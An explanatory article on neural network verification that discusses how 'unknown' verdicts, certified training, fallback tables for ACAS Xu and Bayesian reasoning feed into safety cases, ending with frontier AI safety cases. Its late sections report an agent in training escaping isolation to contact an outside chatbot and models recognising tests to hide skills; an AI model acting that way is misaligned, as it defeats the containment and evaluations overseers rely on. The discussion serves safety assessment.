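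There seems to be no public record of an aircraft project qualifying a neural network verifier, though manufacturers don't have to publish such records and one may have done so privately. Qualification is probably the easier part. To do roughly what TQL-5 calls for, a company could write operational requirements for a tool like PyRAT, restrict them to small ReLU networks on a CPU, and assemble test cases with known answers from a benchmark such as SAT ReLU. It would be much harder to show that the proofs hold for the network as compiled for the aircraft's processor, and harder still to write requirements complete enough for proofs to replace tests. ACAS Xu may be the best candidate, because its networks imitate a lookup table that already gives the intended advice for every entry.

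## What designers do with the unproved part

An engineer who gets "unknown" for a property that a design depends on can change the analysis, the claim, the inputs, the network or the system around it. In the worked example, the interrupted run proved y ≤ 0.75 and left x between 0.5 and 0.75 unresolved. Two more cuts would prove y ≤ 0.6. The engineer could instead claim only y ≤ 0.8, make the system reject inputs in the unresolved region, switch to the rewritten network with the exact triangle bound, or have separate trusted code compute 1 − x in that region.

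### More computation or a narrower claim

Some verifiers already increase their computation in stages. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV in 2025 first searched for a counterexample, then tried a coarse approximation, then a finer one, and finally an exact analysis where possible. Better algorithms can also reduce the computation needed. A new technique in α,β-CROWN cut the running time by over 50% on one class of problems from control theory, but halving the time may allow only one more round of splits.

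A narrower claim can save much more work. Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, reports an experiment that divided the inputs of ACAS Xu into boxes and checked whether a network's advice in each box matched the original look-up table. With all five inputs free to vary, there were 36.8 million boxes. Fixing the speeds of both aircraft reduced the number to 304,000.

| Network | Proved, speeds fixed | Time | Proved, speeds free | Time |
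| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 84% | 5 days | not finished | over a year |
| Adversarially trained | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| Built with deel-lip, which limits how fast outputs can change | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

For the adversarially trained network, fixing the speeds reduced the time from 29 days to 17 hours, but the proofs then cover only one pair of speeds. The table also shows that the choice of network can matter more than the time limit, since the deel-lip network had more proofs after 26 minutes than the original had after five days.

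### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Certified training makes provability one of the goals of training. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a classifier, let mᵢ be the correct label's lead over wrong label i. The usual loss is

log(1 + sum of exp(−mᵢ))

which is close to 0 when every lead is large. Ordinary training uses the leads at the original image. Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the leads at the worst image it finds. Certified training uses guaranteed lower limits on the leads over the whole input set, normally from interval arithmetic. Training can follow gradients through the interval calculation, so it changes the weights in ways that raise those limits. Once all of them are positive, intervals alone prove the image robust.

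Suppose there are two labels, and the lead is 2 at the original image and 1 at the worst image an attack finds, while the interval limit on the lead is −3. The corresponding losses are 0.13, 0.31 and 3.05. The true worst-case loss lies between the last two.

Training on intervals alone restricts the network so much that it loses accuracy, so current methods combine the last two losses. A method called MTL-IBP uses

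α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (attack loss)

With α = 0.1, the example gives 0.59. Another method, SABR, computes intervals only for a smaller box around the image that the attack found. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper limit on the worst case, but this doesn't make the final proofs unsound, because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

Surprisingly, training with loose intervals works better than training with tighter relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations from earlier work: tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to reduce, and interval training produces networks on which intervals are unusually accurate.

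Training can make a network much easier to verify. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares training methods on MNIST digits with pixel changes of up to 0.1. An adversarially trained network labelled 99.47% of images correctly and withstood attacks on 98.97%, but the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. A network trained with intervals labelled 98.87% correctly, a loss of 0.6 points, and withstood attacks on 98.27%. Its certified accuracy was 98.26%, which left only 0.01 points unproved.

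Results on photographs are much less favourable. Melis and colleagues add a teacher network to the method. The network being trained learns to give attacked images the same probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the originals, while an interval loss keeps its robustness provable. On CIFAR-10 they report 79.21% ordinary and 65.08% certified accuracy for changes of 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% for 8/255. Certified accuracy is less than one point higher than for De Palma's networks, and ordinary accuracy is 1.5 to 2.4 points lower. At 2/255, the newer network that Ladner and colleagues list is better on both measures.

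Such small differences are weak evidence that one method is better. Kaulen and colleagues tuned each certified training method for many balances between ordinary and certified accuracy, instead of the single balance that most papers report. Several older methods improved, and recent progress turned out smaller than claimed, especially for larger input changes. SABR was generally better at high ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP was generally better at high certified accuracy.

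The loss of ordinary accuracy may decide whether an engineer uses certified training. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, De Palma's adversarially trained teacher was about 9 points more accurate than the provable network of Melis and colleagues at 2/255, and the error rate of their network at 8/255 would be too high for all but a few applications. Certified training also leaves some unknowns, since about 5% of tasks on such networks still timed out in the large study described earlier. Retraining also produces a different network, so the engineer has to repeat any tests of the old one.

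### Restricting the inputs

A system can refuse inputs for which it has no proof, but then it does nothing useful for them. A less drastic option is to round the inputs. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) adds a first layer that moves every input to the nearest point on a fixed grid. The rest of the network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so a verifier can settle any property by running the network on all of them, which takes nearly the same time for every property. If the deployed hardware always gives the same output for the same input, the engineer can do the runs on that hardware, which also accounts for rounding errors in the network's arithmetic.

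In the worked example, rounding x to multiples of 0.25 leaves nine possible inputs. Nine runs show that y never exceeds 0.5, which proves "y ≤ 0.6". A coarser grid makes proofs easier but the system less accurate. Rounding x to whole numbers leaves only −1, 0 and 1, where the output is always 0, so the rounded system satisfies "y ≤ 0.4" although the original network does not. This proof is valid for the system as built, but that system outputs 0 at x = 0.5, where the original outputs 0.5.

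The method depends on having few inputs. Five inputs with 41 values each give 116 million combinations, which a computer can work through, but an image has thousands of inputs and far too many combinations.

### The hybrid ACAS Xu

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that keeps part of the original look-up table as a fallback. The full table is too large for most avionics hardware, but it defines the correct advice because it is part of an accepted standard.

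The table stores scores for each piece of advice at fixed input values, which divide the input space into boxes whose corners are table entries. The design assumes speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second and no vertical separation. This leaves three inputs (the distance to the intruder, the angle to it and its heading) and the 304,000 boxes mentioned above. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, but they do not prove it.

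A network passes in a box if the table lists, for that box, every piece of advice the network can give there. The table lists only one piece of advice for 87% of the boxes, so the network has to match it. The other boxes lie on a boundary between different pieces of advice, and the network may give any of them. DeepPoly checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes. Two complete verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly left unknown.

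In flight, a small program finds the box that contains the current inputs. If the verifiers proved the property for that box, the system uses the network. Otherwise it uses the stored extract of the table, which covers every box without a proof, whether the network differs from the table there or the verifiers failed to decide. Handling an "unknown" verdict therefore takes a little memory, and designers don't have to find out whether the property was true.

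The share of boxes left to the table depends on the network, and the published figures disagree. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports table extracts of 162 and 39 kilobytes for the two selected networks. At 24 bytes per box, that would be about 2.2% and 0.5% of the boxes, with the network handling the rest. The 2021 paper's text gives only about 4 kilobytes for each. For the older networks used with Reluplex, it gives 974 kilobytes, or about 13% of the boxes, while Pagetti's later table implies 16%.

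Extending the design to all speeds would take more memory. The best network in Pagetti's experiment left about 2.4 million of the 36.8 million boxes unproved. Each unproved box would need 40 bytes, so the list alone would take nearly 100 megabytes.

Christensen and colleagues built a version that needs no verifier. They used two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical advice, ran the networks on every grid point, and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong:

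| System | Grid points | Handled by networks | Handled by table | Total size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 0.35% | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 2.23% | 222.83 MiB |

The guarantee holds only at grid points, so the system rounds its inputs, whereas the original tables interpolate between entries. The horizontal grid has 41 values for each angle. If they are evenly spaced, rounding can change an angle by up to 4.5 degrees.

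Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB needed for the full ACAS X table. That comparison makes the design look better than it is, because the simplified systems have far fewer grid points. Storing one byte of advice per grid point would take only 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 34.8 MiB for the vertical one, so a plain table would be smaller than either hybrid. The networks might save memory on the full ACAS Xu, which would have about 1.2 billion states in each part, but Christensen and colleagues do not test that.

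### When a fallback is available

A fallback needs a component that is safe on its own and a reliable test of when to use it. ACAS Xu has a trusted table to fall back on, and it can tell which box the aircraft is in by comparing a few numbers with the edges of the boxes. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because the network only has to imitate a known correct answer.

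The fallback can be much less capable than the network if its action is safe. Pagetti describes a drone that looks for an emergency landing zone with a camera and aborts the flight if it finds none. With images, it is hard to decide when to distrust the network. Proofs cover small regions around known images, so using the network only inside those regions would send almost every new photograph to the fallback.

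Engineers can instead use a monitor that estimates whether an image resembles the training data. Pagetti objects that nobody has defined how much an image must change before it counts as different, and that even a perfect monitor would reject some images that the network handles correctly. Her group prefers monitors that predict the network's errors, which is a better goal. But these predictions can also be wrong, so they can't provide the guarantee that the boxes do for ACAS Xu.

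Language models have the same problem. A chatbot can refuse to answer, which is sometimes a safe fallback, but its designers have no list of unproved input boxes to determine which texts it should refuse.

For some controllers, checking the action is easier than checking the input. In Komendantskaya's car example, a short program could compare the gap with the braking threshold and apply the brakes whenever the network fails to. This requires a formula for which actions are safe, which engineers often have for a vehicle but not for the correct label of a photograph.

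### True but unhelpful claims

A designer can almost always get a proof by weakening the claim enough. In the worked example, "y ≤ 1" is easy to prove, but it is useless if the system fails when y exceeds 0.6.

Research on ACAS Xu shows that this danger is real. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that most of this research concerns a network's answer at one moment, but the system is meant to avoid collisions over a whole encounter. They analysed an approximation of the whole encounter and found the early prototype unsafe, even with perfect sensors, ideal manoeuvres, and an intruder that flies straight. Proofs about single answers can all be correct and still miss this problem.

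The best protection against weakening a property after a failed proof is to derive the property from the hazard. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer start from a set of control actions separately proved safe for unlimited time. The verifier then only has to show that the network stays within that set. If the verifier can't show this, the designer knows that weakening the property would break the safety argument.

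Leaving out part of the input space is harmless if the network's decisions there cannot affect safety, and *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes how to identify such regions. Doing so because the verifier timed out is much riskier. Damour and colleagues found that the boxes DeepPoly could not settle were mainly those where ACAS Xu tells the aircraft to turn, so dropping them would remove many of the encounters the system is meant to handle.

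The designer should also report how much of the input space the claim leaves out. Vidot's (2022) thesis on certifying avionics, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, computes lower and upper limits on how much of the space violates a property, and applies the method to a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. For "y ≤ 0.6" after three cuts, those limits would be 0 and one eighth of the input range.

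As a simple final check, designers can test the property on an obviously useless network. A network that always answers "clear of conflict" satisfies the ACAS Xu property that forbids strong turns at large vertical separation, but it fails the one about an intruder directly ahead.

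## How an unknown verdict counts as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) describes how engineers build one. They state claims about which losses to avoid and how often each may occur, gather evidence about the system and its development, and argue that the evidence supports the claims. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) adds that a case needs a boundary between the system and its environment, and a description of the conditions in which the designer claims the system is safe.

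Engineers also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Suppose the network from the worked example controls something, and the claim is that its output y never exceeds 0.6 in use. The evidence is the interrupted run that proved this for seven eighths of the input range. Several defeaters are obvious:

| Reason for doubt | Possible answer |
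| --- | --- |
| A violation may exist for x between 0.5 and 0.75 | Finish the proof, or show that x stays out of that region |
| The verifier may have given a false proof | Check a certificate with a separate program |
| Rounding may push the deployed network's output above 0.6 | Bound the rounding error |
| x may leave the range from −1 to 1 | Reject such inputs |

The first row comes from the "unknown" verdict. The work needed to answer it depends on whether the engineer treats "unknown" as a failure, as no evidence, or as evidence to weigh.

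### Three policies

An engineer who treats "unknown" as a failure assumes the property is false until somebody proves it. The engineer doesn't have to estimate how good the verifier is at finding violations, and this approach can't make an unsafe system look safe unless a proof is wrong. It suits properties whose violation could kill people, and systems with a safe fallback, such as the hybrid ACAS Xu, which uses the stored table wherever a proof is missing.

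A strict rule can, however, reject the better network. For example, it would reject the adversarially trained teacher from De Palma's experiments in favour of the easier-to-verify network trained to imitate it, which made more mistakes on ordinary images. If those mistakes are also dangerous, rejecting the teacher may increase the total risk.

Treating "unknown" as no evidence means leaving the run out of the argument and relying on other evidence, usually tests. DO-333, the avionics supplement on formal methods, works roughly this way, since an unproved property leaves an objective open for the applicant to meet by other means. The policy is right when a tool crashes or doesn't support one of the network's operations, because neither outcome depends on whether the property is true. It also avoids inventing probabilities. But it can mislead an engineer who assumed the property was true before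 the run and keeps that assumption after the unknown verdict.

To weigh an "unknown" verdict, an engineer compares how often the verifier returns it for true properties and for false ones. A timeout after a thorough search for counterexamples is stronger evidence that the property holds than a timeout without such a search, and only this policy takes the difference into account. It works best when the engineer has measured the tool on similar problems and some doubt is acceptable, such as when choosing which properties to test first.

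### Weighing an unknown with Bayes' rule

Let p be the engineer's belief, before the run, that the property is true. Let c be the rate at which the verifier proves true properties, and f the rate at which it refutes false ones. Leaving false proofs aside for now, a true property gets "unknown" with probability 1 − c and a false one with probability 1 − f. Bayes' rule then gives

P(true | unknown) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

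Suppose p = 0.9, c = 0.8 and f = 0.7. Of 1,000 properties, 900 are true, and 180 of those get "unknown". The other 100 are false, and 30 of those get "unknown". An "unknown" therefore lowers the belief from 0.9 to 180/210, or 0.857. If f is 0.95 instead, only 5 false properties get "unknown", and the belief rises from 0.9 to 180/185, or 0.973.

An "unknown" raises belief that the property holds only if f is greater than c, meaning the verifier is better at refuting false properties than at proving true ones. If developers improve the proof method until c reaches 0.95 but leave f at 0.7, belief after an "unknown" falls to 0.6. The tool is now more useful because it leaves far fewer properties unsettled, but the ones it does leave are more likely to be false.

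Results from earlier sections show shifts in both directions. In the table, the starting belief is the share of true properties among those that a stronger method settled:

| Method and problems | c | f | Belief before | Belief after "unknown" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triangle bounds, normally trained digit classifier | 0.85 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| SuperSimple, ACAS Xu | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
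| SuperSimple, safeNLP | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

Triangle bounds alone never refute a property, so an "unknown" from them lowers the belief that the property holds. Adding an attack that found 90% of the violations would reverse this, raising the belief after an "unknown" from 0.56 to 0.93. SuperSimple runs an attack first and has a weak proof method, so most of its unknowns are for true properties, including all 257 on safeNLP.

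### Why the rates are hard to know

The last two rows were possible only because α,β-CROWN had settled every instance in both benchmarks, which is unusual for difficult problems. Zhou and colleagues point out that benchmarks typically lack a known answer for exactly those instances where no tool has found a proof or a counterexample.

On the CORA benchmark, SuperSimple left 33 of 180 instances unsettled. α,β-CROWN proved four more and found one more counterexample, which suggests that the property holds in about 80% of SuperSimple's unknowns. But 28 instances remain open, so the real share could be anywhere from 12% to 97%.

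Undiscovered counterexamples make the measured f too high. Suppose an attack finds 95 of the 100 known violations in a benchmark, and another 40 exist that nobody has found. The measured f is 0.95, but the real one is 95/140, or 0.68. With p = 0.9 and c = 0.8, the belief after an "unknown" should be 0.85 instead of 0.97, so an engineer who used the measured rate would raise the belief when it should fall. SoundnessBench is an extreme case because its planted counterexamples had to survive strong attacks. If f is 0, the belief falls to 0.64.

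The rates also vary between networks. SuperSimple proved 99% of the properties that α,β-CROWN proved on malbeware, but none of the properties that α,β-CROWN proved on CIFAR-100. A value of c from one benchmark may therefore be useless for another.

Running a second tool doesn't necessarily help. If two tools both have c = 0.8 and f = 0.7, and their failures are independent whether the property is true or false, the first "unknown" lowers the belief from 0.9 to 0.857 and the second lowers it to 0.8. But if the second tool uses the same attack and bounds as the first, its "unknown" was predictable and the belief should stay at 0.857.

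An engineer can handle some of this with ranges. If c is between 0.7 and 0.9 and f is between 0.6 and 0.95, the belief after an "unknown" is between 0.69 and 0.98. If the decision would be the same at both ends, the engineer doesn't need better estimates. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to use the lower end, or to treat the property as unproved and rely on a fallback.

### How much a proof adds

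A "proved" verdict needs the same treatment, because verifiers sometimes give false proofs. Let r be the rate at which a tool answers "proved" when the property is false. Then

P(true | proved) = pc / [pc + (1 − p)r]

With p = 0.9, c = 0.8 and r = 0.01, the belief is 0.72/0.721, or 0.9986. If the prior p is 0.5 instead, the belief is 0.988. A proof about a network from an untrusted supplier therefore deserves less confidence than the same proof about a network that has already passed extensive tests, unless the proof comes with a certificate that a reliable program has checked.

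The value of r is hard to measure too. With a prior of 0.9, r has to be below about 0.0007 to bring the remaining doubt below 1 in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the verifier on about 4,200 false properties without a single false proof, whereas SoundnessBench has only 206 hidden counterexamples.

### The risk left by a partial proof

When a verifier has proved a property for part of the input set, the question for a safety case is how often the system will operate in the rest. For one randomly chosen input from operation,

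P(violation) ≤ P(input is in the unproved region) + P(the proof is wrong)

A violation can occur only if the input comes from the unproved region or a proof is wrong. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every unproved input is a violation and a wrong proof always leads to one. A proof counts as wrong if anything, such as a rounding error or a misread file, stops it from applying to the deployed system.

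In the worked example, the unproved region is x between 0.5 and 0.75, one eighth of the range. If x is spread evenly, the first term is 12.5%. But if the system normally holds x near 0.6, so that x is in the unproved region 70% of the time, the first term is 70%.

The difference between a region's share of the input volume and its share of use can be larger with more inputs. Suppose a network has five inputs, and the unproved region is the middle half of each one's range. That region is about 3% of the total volume (0.5⁵). If each input is in its middle half 90% of the time, independently of the others, the region accounts for 59% of use (0.9⁵). Similarly, the ACAS Xu boxes that DeepPoly left unsettled may be rare among all boxes but common in the encounters that matter.

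Engineers can estimate the first term from operating records. If none of 3,000 independent inputs from normal operation falls in the unproved region, the chance of entering it is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Tests inside the region can lower the bound, because the first term is the chance of entering the region multiplied by the chance of a violation once there. If the system enters the region 2% of the time and tests show that at most 0.1% of inputs there cause a violation, the product is at most 0.002%.

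That is a rate per input. A controller that makes ten decisions per second makes 36,000 in an hour, so a rate of 0.002% gives about 0.7 expected violations per hour. The estimate also assumes that operating conditions stay the same and that nobody is choosing the inputs, since an attacker could enter the unproved region every time.

### Possible perfection

The two terms in the bound are different kinds of probability. The first describes how inputs vary from moment to moment, which Rushby calls aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world. A proof is either right or wrong, so the second term describes how much an assessor knows about it. Rushby calls this epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world.

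Rushby uses this distinction to connect proofs with the failure rates that regulators set. The probability of a catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft should be about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Random testing can measure software failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴, but Rushby cites a calculation that testing for the required rate could take 114,000 years. Developers therefore argue that the software is correct, but this argument doesn't directly give a failure rate.

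The link is an idea from Bev Littlewood, that software may be "possibly perfect". Perfect software never fails, however long it operates. This is a stronger condition than meeting the requirements, because the requirements have to be right too. Perfect software contributes nothing to the failure rate, so

P(failure) = P(failure | imperfect) × P(imperfect) ≤ P(imperfect)

An assessor who is 99.99% confident that a program is perfect can therefore claim a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ on each demand.

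The idea is most useful for two-channel systems, in which a complex program does the work and a simple monitor watches for danger. One can't normally multiply the failure rates of two programs, because they may fail on the same inputs. But Littlewood and Rushby showed that one can multiply the complex program's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If both are 10⁻⁴, the system's failure probability is 10⁻⁸.

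Rushby suggests allocating most of the monitor's 10⁻⁴ to errors in stating the property and gaps in the analysis, with about 10⁻⁵ for an unsound tool. Rushby considered unsoundness the least of these concerns because no false claim from a major verification system was known to have caused trouble outside that system. Neural network verifiers don't have that record, and after Marabou's unsound results on vision transformers and the bug in auto_LiRPA, 10⁻⁵ seems far too optimistic for them without checked certificates. Even Rushby's figure assumes a trusted core or checker.

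An "unknown" can't support a claim of possible perfection at this level. With p = 0.9 and c = 0.8, reducing the doubt to 10⁻⁴ would require f to be at least 0.9998, so the search would have to miss fewer than 1 in 5,000 violations. The effect of an "unknown" on the safety case therefore depends on which channel it concerns. If a neural network steers the car and a short verified program applies the brakes, an unproved property of the network may be acceptable, but an unproved property of the braking program would remove most of the support for the case.

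### Conservative Bayesian methods

In conservative Bayesian methods, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. Rushby does this by assuming that imperfect software always fails. Once a system has passed some tests, that assumption is too pessimistic, because software that always fails would not have passed.

Suppose the network passes n tests drawn at random from real operation. If the property is false, each input has some unknown probability q of violating it. The chance of passing n tests and then failing on the next input is q(1 − q)ⁿ, which is always below 1/(2.718n), whatever the value of q. Since the chance of passing all the tests is at least p,

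P(next input fails | n tests passed) ≤ [(1 − p)/p] × 1/(2.718n)

The p here is the belief after the verifier's verdict but before the tests. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the bounds are:

| Verdict before the tests | Belief p | Bound on failure for the next input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proved, r = 0.01 | 0.9986 | 5 in 100 million |
| Unknown, f = 0.7 | 0.857 | 6 in a million |
| Unknown, f = 0 | 0.643 | 20 in a million |

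The bounds for the two "unknown" verdicts differ by only a factor of about three, although one assumes a fairly good search for counterexamples and the other a useless one. Testing can therefore make up for much of the uncertainty about f, and an "unknown" plus many realistic tests may be enough for a modest reliability target. The proof still gives a bound over 100 times lower than the first "unknown" does. To lower the bound to 10⁻⁹ per input, the system would have to pass about 510,000 tests without a failure after the proof, or about 61 million after the first "unknown". Even then, a controller that makes ten decisions per second would have a bound of about 4 in 100,000 per hour, far above the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

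This calculation covers only random failures. Normal operation would almost never reach a violation as small as those in SoundnessBench, so such a violation barely affects the bound, but an attacker might still reach it.

### Assurance 2.0 and the limits of numbers

A safety case usually depends on many claims. Suppose a component has 40 requirements, and a verifier proves 39 of them and returns "unknown" for the last. The belief that a requirement holds is 0.9986 for each proved one and 0.857 for the unknown one. The chance that at least one requirement fails can't exceed the sum of the individual doubts, so the belief that all 40 hold is at least 0.80. The unknown accounts for 0.14 of the total doubt of 0.20, more than twice as much as the 39 proofs combined.

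Assurance 2.0, a method Rushby helped develop, combines estimates of this kind with a systematic search for defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends such techniques to AI developers, but warns of "very significant difficulties" in obtaining credible numbers. According to the paper, the techniques should still improve safety cases, because assessors have to consider many possible sources of doubt. It also recommends that people from outside the company search for defeaters.

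That position is sensible for network verification too. The figure of 0.80 depends on guesses about c, f and r, so it would be a poor basis for approving an aircraft. But under almost any reasonable guesses, the unproved requirement deserves more attention than the proved ones.

### Inconclusive evidence about frontier AI

Safety cases for the most capable AI systems can't rely on proofs about every input, so they use tests, monitoring and containment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has helped develop templates for these safety cases, including one for inability arguments, which claim that a model is safe because it lacks the skills to cause a given harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes a checklist of defeaters for inability arguments about cyberattacks.

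The evidence for inability is a set of evaluations in which the model fails to do something dangerous. No evaluation can prove that the skill is absent, so the evaluations are like a verifier with c = 0. A negative result raises belief in inability if f, the chance of exposing the skill when the model has it, is above 0. Belief rises from a prior of 0.5 to 0.77 if f is 0.7, but only to 0.56 if f is 0.2.

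A model that recognises a test and hides a skill lowers f, much as a hidden counterexample does. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's training guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

Developers have no common rule for counting inconclusive results. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to impose requirements but offers to help the industry develop best practice that could later inform standards.

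OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's approach in three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. This rule is close to treating "unknown" as a failure, though how strict it is depends on the standard and the people who apply it.

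OpenAI also has a kind of fallback during research, when it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. On September 20, an agent in training got around the isolation through a badly configured internet address service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. Several layers of protection are better than one, but Rushby's warning about multiplying failure rates applies here, because a capable model might find a way past two layers at once.

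OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Some of its rules still deal directly with missing answers. Under these rules, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A colleague also has to write a report looking for flaws in the safety case, the training team has to respond to it, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. A new problem that might invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause all affected training. These procedures are good for finding defeaters, but the colleague works for the same company, whereas *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls for outsiders.

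OpenAI has acted on inconclusive evidence before. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that in December 2025 the company was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites "preliminary evidence" that its Astra model might reach the company's highest level of cyber risk. By then, OpenAI had paused some of the new model's training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because of a separate security incident. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company had concluded from further evaluations that Astra met the threshold, so waiting for firm evidence would have delayed the precautions.

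Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that this kind of caution will last. Westover considers a scheme in which a company must halt if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing, which on paper treats "unknown" as a failure. But Westover expects that assessments often won't produce strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high, and that commercial pressure will lead people to accept weak arguments. Auditors would then be counting a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, with far too high an estimate of f. Westover prefers rules that don't depend on determining whether a model is safe, such as a six-month wait before companies may use new models for AI research.

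The objection is strongest where nobody can estimate f, which is normal for new capabilities. It means that a company should have to say in advance what it will do if the evidence remains inconclusive. It doesn't show that safety cases are useless, and Westover agrees that risk assessment is important.

### What a safety case should disclose

Selective reporting can make any of these calculations misleading. Suppose an engineer tries ten verifiers, each with a false-proof rate of 0.01 and independent bugs, and reports only that one of them proved the property. The chance that at least one tool "proves" a false property is 9.6%, not 1%. A prior of 0.9 then rises to at most 0.99 instead of 0.9986, and a reader who doesn't know about the other nine runs can't correct for them.

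A safety case should therefore list every instance tried, including those missing from the final claim. For an invented case with 200 properties, the disclosure might look like this:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Instances | 200 properties, chosen before the first run; none dropped |
| Verdicts | 170 proved, 6 violated, 24 unknown |
| Reasons for the unknowns | 17 timeouts, 3 out of memory, 4 unsupported operations |
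| Budgets | 1,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes per instance, with the hardware, tool versions and settings |
| Search for counterexamples | The attacks used, the number of starts, and results on problems with planted violations |
| Repeated attempts | Every other tool, time limit and input range tried, with its verdict |
| Treatment of the unknowns | 15 covered by a fallback, 9 tested on 10,000 operational inputs each |

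The number of properties with each verdict matters because the same results allow very different summaries. The engineer could truthfully write that 97% of the settled properties hold, which leaves out the unknowns, or that the verifier proved 85% of all properties, which includes them in the total.

The six violations belong in the record even if the engineer later fixes them by retraining. After retraining, the engineer needs to rerun the verifier on all 200 properties, and it may return "unknown" for some that it proved before.
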